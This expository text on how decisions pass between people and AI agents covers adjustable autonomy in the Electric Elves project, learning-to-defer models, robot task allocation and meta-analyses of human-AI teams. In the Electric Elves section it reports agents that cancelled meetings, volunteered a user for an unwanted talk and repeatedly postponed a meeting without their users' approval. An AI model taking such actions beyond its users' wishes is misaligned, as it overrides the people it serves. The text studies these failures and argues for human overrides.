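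Participants could welcome a suggestion at one moment and find the same suggestion a nuisance at another. One liked suggestions while brainstorming but did not want new branches once she had settled on a direction. Another ignored suggestions when he was confident and welcomed them when he had no idea how to proceed. In Horvitz's terms, the utilities changed within a single session, so a threshold set at the start would soon have been wrong.

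Several participants also found the choice between accepting and rejecting suggestions too narrow. One wanted to leave a suggestion in another branch for the time being. Another worried that a very proactive AI would reduce him to clicking "accept" on questions he should work out himself.

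## When should a decision pass from one party to the other?

LookOut's thresholds assume that the user answers when prompted. But people are often in meetings or away from their phones, so an agent also needs a way to decide how long to wait for an answer and what to do if none comes. Research on adjustable autonomy addresses this problem. The term covers designs in which a machine's freedom to decide can rise or fall during the work, whether the person or the machine starts the change.

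### The Electric Elves

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California began using a team of software agents called the Electric Elves. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how the agents decided when to consult their users. Each user had an agent named Friday, which tracked her location and could reach her at her workstation or on a mobile device. The agents faced four decisions: whether a user would get to a meeting on time, whether she was willing to give a research talk, when to close the auction in which agents bid for speaking slots on their users' behalf, and whether to order lunch and what to order.

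The meeting decision was the most common and the hardest. The user usually knew better than Friday whether she would be on time. But asking her interrupted her, and her colleagues might already be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for her reply.

In the first design, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, then asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used her answers to build two decision trees (branching sets of rules). One predicted her choice, and the other determined whether to ask her.

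When its rules required Friday to ask the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues wasted time in the meeting room. The researchers then added a limit: if the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday decided. This helped, but round-the-clock use brought new failures. Tambe's Friday generalised too far from its training examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. After a timeout, it also volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give. Pynadath's Friday reached the time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

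A single handover could not work well here. The whole team depended on the user's reply once Friday gave her the decision, and if Friday took it back after five minutes, it often had no more information than when it had asked. The five-minute limit was also the same no matter how serious a wrong decision would be. A short postponement would often have given the user time to answer, but Friday did not weigh that option against the risk of deciding badly.

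### Planning more than one step

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. Each step either gives someone the decision or changes the team's arrangements to allow more time. They write "H(5)A" for asking the human, waiting up to five minutes, and then letting the agent decide. "HDA" adds a delaying step, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes, before the agent decides. The sequence ends when whoever has control decides. The agent can consult someone who is very capable but hard to reach because it can take the decision back before the delay does serious harm.

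The agent should choose the strategy with the highest expected utility:

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until then. The formula takes every moment at which a decision might come, subtracts the cost of delay from the value of the decision, and averages the results according to how likely each moment is. If the agent asks a person and takes over at time T, the formula has two parts:

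EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_person(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

A delaying step does some harm but reduces the harm caused by the waiting that follows. In the case Scerri and colleagues worked out, such a step was most useful when the chance of an answer was neither very high nor very low, because extra time helps little when someone is about to answer or cannot be reached.

### When does waiting pay?

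A simplified case, with invented numbers, illustrates the choice. An agent has asked a person for a decision. She answers at a rate of r per minute, her decision would be better than the agent's by d, and delay costs w per minute. Waiting a moment longer brings an expected gain of r × d per minute and costs w per minute, so it pays as long as

r × d > w.

Suppose r = 0.1, so that she takes ten minutes to answer on average, and w = 0.02. If her decision is better by 0.3, waiting gains 0.03 per minute and the agent should wait. If her decision is better by only 0.1, waiting gains 0.01 per minute and the agent should act at once. A better agent should therefore wait less, and should sometimes decide even when the person would decide better.

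A person can also lose decisions by being hard to reach. The researchers estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. If w is still 0.02, waiting is worthwhile when d is above 0.1 for a user at a workstation, but only when d is above 1.2 for a user on a handheld.

If r, d and w stay constant, the comparison gives the same result every minute, so the agent should either act at once or wait for as long as it takes. Scerri and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their general model. A time limit makes sense only if one of these values changes. Suppose w, the loss from each minute of delay, starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.001 every minute as people in a meeting room lose patience. With r at 0.1, the agent should wait up to 20 minutes if d is 0.3, up to ten if d is 0.2, and not at all if d is 0.1. A long silence may also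 mean that the person never saw the question, which lowers r and gives the agent another reason to stop waiting.

The quantity d is the hardest to estimate because rare, severe errors can account for most of it. If an agent makes an error that causes a loss of 300 once in every 1,000 decisions, and the person would never make it, that error alone adds 0.3 to d. Yet a record of 100 past decisions has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such error. An agent that overrates its own judgement also underestimates d, and so takes over too early.

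The case also leaves out decisions that only the person may make. If the pharmacy needs a doctor's signature, her silence does not give the software the right to sign, however small d is. The software can ask again, find another doctor, or take a holding measure that the hospital already allows.

### Choosing the next step as things change

A strategy that suits a user at her desk may not suit her once she leaves the building. Scerri and colleagues therefore had Friday choose its steps with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for planning a series of actions under uncertainty. The designer specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. An algorithm then finds the best action for every state, accounting for what is likely to follow. Because the probabilities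 depend only on the current state and action, the state must include anything from the past that matters.

Each meeting had 2,800 states, which combined facts such as the user's location, the time left and whether she had replied. Friday could ask her what to do, wait, postpone the meeting, cancel it, or announce that she would or would not attend. In one possible run, it asked, waited when no reply came, and then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes. Each further postponement carried a larger penalty, and the designers ruled out a fourth.

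The next table gives the expected utility, in arbitrary units, of three simple strategies. The values depend on the researchers' estimates of costs and response times.

| Meeting | User's location | Decide at once | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user active | Her office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, user active | Away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
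| Small, user active | The meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large, user passive | Her office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user passive | Away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large, user passive | The meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Asking almost tripled the expected utility when the user was in her office before a small meeting, but added nothing when she was away before a large one. Asking and then waiting indefinitely was far worse than any of these strategies in all six situations, because the penalty for delay grows exponentially in the model.

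Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were postponed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the postponements on their own. The agents also chose the speaker in five of seven auctions. People intervened in the other two because of special circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. None of the four earlier failures recurred, and the remaining mistakes were mostly questions the agents asked a few minutes too early.

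This is good evidence that the second design was usable and much better than the first, but weaker evidence that the agents needed such elaborate planning, because the researchers did not compare the system with a simpler one that used well-chosen time limits. For the auctions, they later found that three lines of code were enough. Bids arrived in much the same pattern each time and the harm from waiting did not change, so the agent could leave the choice to the human team leader for a set period and then make the decision itself. When the researchers replayed the records of three auctions, the simple rule closed the bidding within hours of when the full model did.

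Longer strategies are more useful when conditions vary. In simulations with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 per cent of cases. When delay did very little harm, the agent did best to hand the decision to the most capable party and wait. When delay was very harmful, the agent did best to give that party a brief chance to answer before deciding for itself.

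When the researchers varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday planned to ask its user most often at moderate penalties. When the penalty was low, Friday's mistakes did little harm, so it could decide alone. When the penalty was very high, Friday also decided alone, despite its poor judgement, because it could not risk a slow reply. Under time pressure, a decision may therefore pass to the machine merely because the machine is available, a possibility that matters most in emergencies.

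The agents' authority over schedules also led some users to prefer arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

### What an agent can, may and must do

Friday had considerable change authority because it chose when to give its user a decision and when to take it back. Some of the Elves' users wanted more say over these transfers, and the researchers gave them a tool for setting limits. In the HAVEit car, by contrast, the machine could usually only suggest a change of mode.

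Jeffrey Bradshaw, who co-wrote *Coactive Design*, and his colleagues separate what an agent can do (its abilities) from what it may do (its permissions) and what it must do (its obligations). As Johnson and colleagues explain, Bradshaw assesses ability and freedom from outside constraint separately for each task and situation. Different people may be able to change an agent's abilities, permissions and obligations. Developers can extend its abilities with better software or sensors, and a lost phone signal can reduce them without anyone deciding it. Permissions and obligations change when someone with the authority to set them changes them, and that person need not be the one working with the agent.

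The Elves' users could set rules for what their agents must and must not do. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user could also forbid every action except asking her in certain situations, such as when she was in her office at meeting time and knew she would answer. Other rules could require the agent to take a certain action or reach a certain state. The planning algorithm put prohibitions first, requirements second and expected utility last, so no expected gain could justify breaking a prohibition. If the rules forbade every action in some state, the agent also had to avoid earlier actions that might lead there.

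A rule that forbids a state protects the user's authority more firmly than a high penalty does, since a large enough benefit can always outweigh a penalty. But the rule could not stop an action if Friday's model left out the possibility that it would lead to a forbidden state. Users' rules also left most of the planning to the agent. The researchers combined ten rules from all the users, more than any single user was able or willing to write. These rules removed 1,180 of 2,760 states in one version of the model but still left many possible strategies.

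Johnson and colleagues make the same objection to adjustable autonomy as to scales of automation, and add that joint work creates obligations, such as helping a teammate, even for a party that has no task at the moment. They consider Terrence Fong's collaborative control a first step towards a better approach. It lets a robot ask a person for help perceiving or understanding a situation while both take part in the same action. Similarly, a dosing system could ask a nurse whether a patient's recorded weight is still correct without handing her the dosing decision.

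Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent this kind of partial help. It also cannot represent an agent acting while the user remains free to reverse the action. The model treats each decision in isolation, but a person with many questions to answer will take longer over each one. In the simplified case above, every extra question lowers r for the others, so an agent that asks too often has less reason to wait.

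### When do language-model agents involve a person?

Agents built on language models also have to choose between acting and involving someone else. One approach is to train a model to make that choice. In research on "learning to defer", a model learns which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a human expert. A system called ReHAC learns when a person should intervene in an agent's longer tasks.

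An agent may involve people often because it recognises that they are better placed to act or because it cannot do the work itself, so frequency alone does not show whether it involves them well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a maze to try to separate these explanations in *Who Takes the Lead?* A model and a person each controlled a figure, only one figure could move per turn, and the team succeeded when either figure reached the target. On every turn, the model could move its own figure, ask the person to move in a recommended direction, or hand over the move without a recommendation. The model received the whole maze as text, while the person saw only the area around their figure.

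The researchers first gave four models 50 mazes each to solve alone within ten moves. GPT 5.6 Sol and Command A+ solved all of them, Qwen 3.8 27B solved 98 per cent and Command R solved 22 per cent. The models then played 480 games with people. In each game, the person's route was two steps shorter than the model's, two steps longer or the same length.

The three stronger models almost always moved their own figure first when the person's route was no shorter than theirs. When her route was shorter, GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B involved her on 82.5 per cent of first moves, and Command A+ did so on 77.5 per cent. Command R involved the person on about 60 to 65 per cent of moves over whole games, largely regardless of whose figure was closer.

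Counting requests for help would have been misleading, because the weakest model often involved people when they had no advantage. But the experiment cannot separate Command R's ability to decide when to ask from its ability to find routes, because a model that cannot find its way through a maze will also struggle to tell whose route is shorter. The four human players also wrote the paper, so the results may not hold for other people.

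The maze tests only part of the problem that Friday faced. The person's advantage came from her position rather than her knowledge, so a model could recognise it without noticing any gap in its own understanding. Involving her took one turn, the same as moving the model's own figure, and the game waited for her move. An agent that did well in the maze could still wait too long for an absent user or interrupt a busy one.

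None of the models began a game by handing the person a move without a recommendation. When they involved her, they told her which way to go. She had the authority to choose another direction, but only on moves the model chose to hand over.

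## Who should divide up the work, the person or the machine?

In the maze, the language model chose on every turn which of the two figures moved. Dividing up work is itself a task, and a machine may do it better than a person even if it is no better at the work itself. Researchers have tested this with a robot that assigned jobs to a small assembly team and with software that passed individual pictures to people.

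### A robot that assigns the jobs

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had 24 people each build a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. Each of the model's eight kits involved two jobs, fetching (which included inspection) and assembly, and the team had to finish both within ten minutes of starting to fetch the kit. The participant and the assistant, who was one of the experimenters, could do either job. The robot could only fetch, and it took two minutes per kit, longer than most people. There were about 1.7 million ways to assign the 16 jobs, not counting the order in which they were done.

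Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one, she assigned every job. In another, she chose her own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned everything. The robot's scheduling software always set the order of the jobs and told each team member when to start.

| Who assigned the jobs | Planning time | Building time | Total |
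|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Both | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

The team was fastest when the robot assigned everything. But over four-fifths of the time saved, compared with having the participant plan, was planning time, and participants planned on paper and without practice. Building took 62 seconds less, or about 11 per cent, which is roughly as much as participants gained from practice between their first and third rounds. Practice does not explain the difference, because the researchers balanced the order of the arrangements.

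Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like the shared arrangement best. One participant called planning for three workers a headache. Another, who preferred to do the assigning, found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

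These answers do not show that people would rather have no authority, because whoever worked out the assignments in the experiment also decided them. The robot never drafted a complete plan for the participant to approve or change, so people may have been glad to avoid the planning but not cared about losing the final say. Some participants suggested such an arrangement in their written comments, with the robot assigning the tasks and a person able to override it if, for example, she was bored or overwhelmed.

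When participants had a say, they gave themselves 11 to 12 per cent more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and colleagues connect this with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take and overestimate how long other people's will. That explanation doesn't quite fit, since participants had a list of everyone's expected times.

To find out whether the robot made a difference, the researchers repeated the experiment with 24 participants and a human co-leader in its place. The co-leader could only fetch, worked at the robot's pace, and pretended to write out a schedule while an experimenter ran the same software. Participants again took far longer to plan than the software did, but they had a much weaker preference for giving up control. Their answers differed between the three arrangements on only two questions: whether the team had performed well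 and whether it had finished as fast as possible. They also no longer took on extra work, and when they chose only their own jobs, they took about 11 per cent less than the software would have given them.

People rated the human co-leader as more appreciative and understanding than the robot, but the power to assign jobs improved the robot's ratings more than the human's. The very small p-values for this difference in improvement overstate the evidence, because the test compared every participant in one experiment with every participant in the other, reusing the same 48 people in hundreds of pairs. The human's ratings may also have had less room to rise.

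The participants were students and young professionals who were not at risk of losing their jobs to a robot, and each worked with the team for only one 90-minute session. A factory worker who takes assignments from the same robot for years may feel differently. The task also suited the software, which had a measured time for every job and a full list of constraints. Gombolay and colleagues cite research on aircraft carrier decks in which experienced operators using rules of thumb sometimes planned better than an optimisation algorithm. One Lego task is not enough evidence for their recommendation to give robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team.

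### Knowing when to hand over a case

A planner who knows how long each job takes can divide the work in advance. Someone who hands off individual cases has to judge whether she is about to make a mistake, which is harder.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people and an AI classified images better together than the AI did alone, but only when the AI chose which images to hand over. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, the same researchers' working paper, first submitted in 2019 and later extended, describes the experiments. In the first, 449 online workers each labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels per picture and earning five cents per correct answer.

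One group worked alone. A second group could pass any picture to the AI, an image classifier whose overall accuracy they knew, and earned as much for its correct answers as for their own. They did not see its answers, so they could not use them as advice. A third group labelled every picture, and the researchers later combined each person's answers with the AI's. They used the AI's answer if its confidence was at least 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the person's answer otherwise.

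| Who classified the pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could pass pictures to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, passing pictures to people | 87.0% |

Perfect delegation, where a picture is missed only if both the person and the AI would get it wrong, would have scored 89.9 per cent, so the AI's simple rule captured most of the possible gain. The rule helped even with weak partners, as only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people who could not, and they would have scored higher by passing every picture to the AI without looking at it.

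Dislike of the AI does not seem to be the reason. In a second experiment, 453 people rated how certain they were about each picture from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to pass on every picture they rated below 4, and the computer did this automatically for another group. The share of pictures passed on rose from 13 per cent to about 34 per cent, so people were willing to follow the rule. But accuracy rose only from 74.8 per cent to 76.7 with the advice and 77.5 with the automatic rule, which was no better than the AI alone.

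Fügener and colleagues blame people's poor delegation on a lack of metaknowledge, or knowing what you know. On pictures that at least 70 per cent of people could label, participants were less certain about the harder ones and passed them to the AI more often. On pictures that fewer people could label, neither their certainty nor their rate of delegation varied with difficulty.

People did have some sense of their own ability, though. When they kept a picture, they were right 43 per cent of the time when least certain and 87 per cent when most certain. A second problem, which better self-knowledge would not fix, may have been that the AI struggled with the same pictures as people did. If people under the automatic rule were also right 87 per cent of the time when certain, the AI was right on only about 59 per cent of the pictures it received, well below its average.

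Fügener and colleagues also tried showing people the correct answer and the AI's answer after every picture. This made no measurable difference to how often people delegated or how well they did. But it was a weak test, because the participants, recruited during the pandemic, got barely half the pictures right with or without feedback. When the researchers blurred the pictures in another experiment, the AI's accuracy fell to 54 per cent and people's was 48 per cent. The AI could still reach about 63 per cent by passing pictures to people when its confidence fell below the best threshold. The researchers found that threshold by trying many on the same data, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new pictures.

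The AI's delegation was simulated using answers from people who had labelled all 100 pictures in random order. In practice, people would receive only the pictures the AI found difficult. Fügener and colleagues think this could make the work more interesting, but it could also make it more tiring. They acknowledge that people lose some control if the AI decides when to ask them.

### Learning to defer

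The AI in that experiment compared its confidence with one number, the average accuracy of people. In learning to defer, a model instead estimates how likely the person is to be right on the particular case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together: a classifier, which produces an answer, and a rejector, which determines whether that answer counts or the case goes to the person. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule for a case x is to pass it on when

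P(the person is right | x) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right | x).

Suppose that a radiologist and a model have 100 X-rays to read. The figures are invented.

| Type of X-ray | Number | Model is right | Radiologist is right | Who should read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 95% | 90% | Model |
| Faint | 25 | 80% | 70% | Model |
| With a metal implant | 15 | 60% | 85% | Radiologist |

On average, the model alone would read 86 correctly and the radiologist alone about 84. If the model gave her only the X-rays with implants, together they would get almost 90 right. With a single threshold at her average of 84 per cent, the model would also give her the faint images, which she reads even less accurately than it does. The total would then fall to about 87, and her accuracy on the X-rays she received would fall to 76 per cent, although her skill had not changed.

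The rule can also account for the person's time. If consulting her is c times as bad as making a mistake, the model passes the case to her only when her chance of being right exceeds its own by at least c.

Mozannar and Sontag train the two functions together mainly so that the classifier can specialise in what the person does badly. They describe a person who is always right on the larger of two groups of cases, and a simple model that cannot fit both groups. The model will probably do badly on both if it learns alone, but if it learns with the person, it leaves the larger group to her and concentrates on the smaller. This improves the team but can make the model a worse substitute for her, so a hospital that loses its radiologist could not just give her share of the work to the model.

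### When the person's record is short or out of date

To estimate how likely the radiologist is to be right, the model needs a record of her past decisions and the correct answers. Suppose she reads X-rays with implants correctly 85 per cent of the time, but the model has seen her read only four. There is an 11 per cent chance that she got at least two of them wrong. If she did, and the model relies on those four readings alone, it estimates her accuracy at 50 per cent or less and keeps all such images itself. It then sees no more of her readings of these images, so it has no evidence that could correct the estimate.

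Some researchers try to make do with fewer recorded human decisions. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, developed ways to choose which decisions to collect so that the system needs as few as possible. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that uses a handful of each person's decisions to predict how that person would have handled many other cases, then trains the system on those predictions. In some of its tests, the simulated experts were always right about certain categories and always wrong about the rest. Real people's mistakes are less regular, so a few examples would reveal less about them.

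A long record can also mislead, because a person's accuracy can change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7 per cent in the late morning. If tiredness lowered the radiologist's accuracy on implants from 85 to 55 per cent, the model should read those X-rays itself, but a rule based on her average accuracy would keep sending them to her.

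Mou and colleagues therefore let the rejector take account of the time and whether the person's recent decisions were right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy fell during each working day. The system's ability to tell images with a given finding from those without it rose from 0.792 to 0.836, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make differences between the methods visible, so this result is a poor guide to the likely gain in a hospital. When they replayed the real answers of three people labelling everyday pictures, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

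In a simulated version of the picture task, most of the improvement came from learning when in a session each person tended to tire. Withholding all feedback about recent decisions lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback became more useful when someone departed from her usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only on cases it passes to her. If it rarely passes her any, it cannot detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending her a case to check.

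The person may also be unavailable, as Friday's users often were. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) treats experts' availability and accuracy as separate things that can both change, and tests a method that keeps learning during use. Its hardest test includes experts who drift between perfect accuracy and guessing.

### Dividing work without a record

A language-model agent may have no record of the person it works with. In the maze study by Li and colleagues, in which four of the authors were the human players, the models had to work out from the map which player was better placed. The prompt did not include either player's distance from the target or mention that the teammate was human.

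When the person started closer, the three able models usually kept their own figures still. Over whole games, Qwen 3.8 27B moved its figure on 3 per cent of turns, GPT 5.6 Sol on 5 per cent and Command A+ on 23 per cent. The weaker Command R did not adapt in this way, but its teams still finished 45 per cent of these games, twice the rate with equal routes.

Choosing the right player did not guarantee a good result. Command A+ and its partners finished all 40 games with equal routes but only 35 of the 40 in which the person was closer, although the shortest solution was five moves in both cases. With so few games and players, the difference could be partly luck. But the model also gave worse directions when the person was closer. In those games, 82 per cent of the moves it proposed led towards the target, compared with 98 per cent when the routes were equal. The players had a limited view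 of the maze, so they often had little basis for ignoring the model's recommendations.

### What should the person be able to refuse?

An AI that allocates work gains authority if its allocation takes effect without anyone's approval. The phrase "learning to defer" obscures this, since it suggests the model gives way to the person. In the X-ray example, the radiologist decides 15 cases and never sees the other 85. The model decides those and also chooses which cases she gets, so it has change authority over every X-ray.

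An AI that proposes how to divide the work and waits for approval has initiative but not authority. These experiments offer some evidence that a machine can divide certain kinds of work better than people can, which is a good reason to let it draft the division. But none of them tested this arrangement, so they do not show that the result gets worse when a person can change the draft.

The radiologist first needs to be able to refuse a case, because she may know she is too tired to read an X-ray accurately before her record shows it. The model passed her the case because it is weak at such images, so sending it back would be a poor solution. The hospital needs to provide a second reader or let the case wait.

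She also needs to be able to take back a case that the model has kept. Mou and colleagues say that experts should remain able to override such a system, since a model that wrongly judges an expert unreliable will take over more of that expert's work. But if she took back the 25 faint images because she felt sure of them, the team would get two or three more wrong on average. The experiments on delegation suggest that feeling certain is a poor reason to take back a difficult case. A better reason is having information that the model lacks, such as an older scan from another hospital.

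She can reclaim a case only if she knows about it. One remedy is for her to read a random 5 per cent of the X-rays the model keeps, or about four in every 100 overall, before seeing its answers. This would help show whether the model is overconfident and would provide new evidence of her accuracy, which the model otherwise lacks. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor staff, and want them used only to decide who handles each case.

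Someone at the hospital must also be able to change the rule itself, including c, the weight it gives to the radiologist's time. If c were 0.3, the model would keep all 100 X-rays, because even on implants the radiologist's advantage is only 0.25. Her final say over the cases it sends her would then have no effect.

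## Does a human final say improve the result?

The hospital could have the model read all the X-rays instead of dividing them up, and give the radiologist the final say. She would see each answer and could overrule it. Whether this improves the result depends on how often the model is right and which of its answers she changes.

### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A person reviews its answers, corrects a share h of the wrong ones and wrongly overrules a share f of the right ones. The team gets a case right if the AI is right and she leaves the answer alone, or if the AI is wrong and she corrects it:

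team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The AI alone would score a, so her effect is (1 − a)h − af, the errors she removes minus the errors she adds. Overruling raises accuracy only if

h / f > a / (1 − a).

At 80 per cent accuracy, the AI gives four right answers for every wrong one. A human final say then improves accuracy only if h, the share of the AI's errors that the human corrects, is more than four times f, the share of its right answers that the human changes to wrong ones. At 99 per cent accuracy, h must be more than 99 times f. The table applies this to a doctor who corrects half of the AI's errors.

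| AI accuracy | h/f must exceed | Team accuracy if h = 50% and f = 10% | Highest harmless f if h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 82.0% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 86.0% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 88.0% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.6% | 0.5% |

With the same h and f, the doctor raises the weakest AI's accuracy by two percentage points and lowers the strongest's by more than nine. In practice, both rates would probably change as the AI improved. She might overrule it less often once she learned how rarely it was wrong, which would lower f. But its remaining errors might be harder to spot, which would lower h.

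The doctor's own accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. A doctor who gets 70 per cent of cases right by herself can still improve on an AI that gets 95 per cent right, provided she corrects more of its answers than she spoils. If she overrules ten answers in 1,000, correcting six and spoiling four, the team gets two more right than the AI would alone. If she replaces the AI's answer whenever she would have chosen differently, the team is exactly as accurate as she is alone.

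### When errors differ in cost

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each error she corrects would have cost L on average, and each right answer she spoils costs K, overruling pays when

h / f > [a / (1 − a)] × (K / L).

With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, h must still be 99 times f if L and K are equal. If L is 99 times K, h only has to be larger than f.

A doctor may do better still if she ignores small errors and blocks only plans that look dangerous. As an invented example, suppose an AI drafts 1,000 treatment plans and gets ten wrong. Nine of the errors are minor and do 1 unit of harm each, while the other is a tenfold overdose that does 200 units. The doctor has a 60 per cent chance of catching the overdose, but she also blocks 20 sound plans, and each delay does 1 unit of harm.

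| Expected loss per 1,000 plans | AI alone | With the doctor's veto |
|---|---|---|
| The overdose | 200 | 80 |
| Minor errors | 9 | 9 |
| Sound plans blocked | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 209 | 109 |

If a blocked sound plan counts as a mistake, her veto lowers accuracy from 99 to about 97 per cent, but it nearly halves the expected loss. She could block up to 120 sound plans in every 1,000 before the veto did more harm than good.

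The calculation leaves out the doctor's time. If we subtract 0.1 for each plan she reads, reading all 1,000 subtracts 100 and cancels the whole gain. A wrong veto must also do little harm. If one of the 20 blocked patients needed urgent treatment and we subtracted 100 for the delay, almost none of the benefit would remain. This kind of veto therefore suits decisions that can wait for a second look, and works best if the plans worth reading can be picked out without the doctor's full attention.

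### What the experiments show on average

To find out whether people improve on an AI in practice, researchers need to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The result is called augmentation if the team does better than the person alone, and synergy if it also does better than the AI alone. Augmentation shows that the AI helps the person, but researchers need the comparison with the AI alone to tell whether the person improves on the AI's results.

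Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which puts different measures of performance on one scale:

g = J × (team's mean score − comparison mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within the groups, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects a tendency to overstate differences in small samples. If people average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and teams average 75, g is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

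On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The second figure combines two opposite results. When the person was stronger, the team did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so comparing the team with its stronger member comes close to measuring how their final say affected the result.

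Three of the tasks came from one earlier experiment, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI each time. In two of them the results went in opposite directions:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI alone got 27 of every 100 birds wrong and the team got ten wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63 per cent. With the hotel reviews, people changed four more answers in every 100 from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but their analysis could not test this.

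The effect also depended on the type of task. It was negative when teams chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The positive estimate was based on only 34 results, too few to distinguish it from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because almost all the variation between the results came from real differences between the experiments, not chance. The comparison with the better party is also slightly harsh, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance, and an employer often doesn't know beforehand which party is better.

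### The 2026 update

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cautions that most experiments in the 2024 analysis used simple classifiers that predate today's leading language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) addresses this by analyzing only generative AI, drawing almost entirely on new experiments. As of October 2026, it covers 1,955 results from 420 papers.

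| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern held, but there is much less evidence for one row than for the other. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the figure of −0.35 comes from 54 experiments. It shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the −0.35 figure, from −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps widely with that of the earlier estimate, so the change is not evidence that teams have got worse.

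The update is also less directly about final authority. It included experiments in which a person and a generative AI system worked on a task together, regardless of who made the final decision. The estimated loss of 0.35 therefore covers many kinds of collaboration, only some of which resemble a doctor reviewing an AI's answers.

Teams did relatively better when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, whether compared with people alone (p = 0.005) or with the better party (p = 0.031). The finding is exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and a better result could mean a smaller loss rather than a gain. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned subtasks in advance, too few to draw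 a firm conclusion.

AI agents did nearly all of this review. They searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on a different company's model recheck random samples of 30. The second agent agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. But even when a sample of 30 papers contains no errors, almost one in ten of all the papers could have one, and two language models may misread the same table in the same way.

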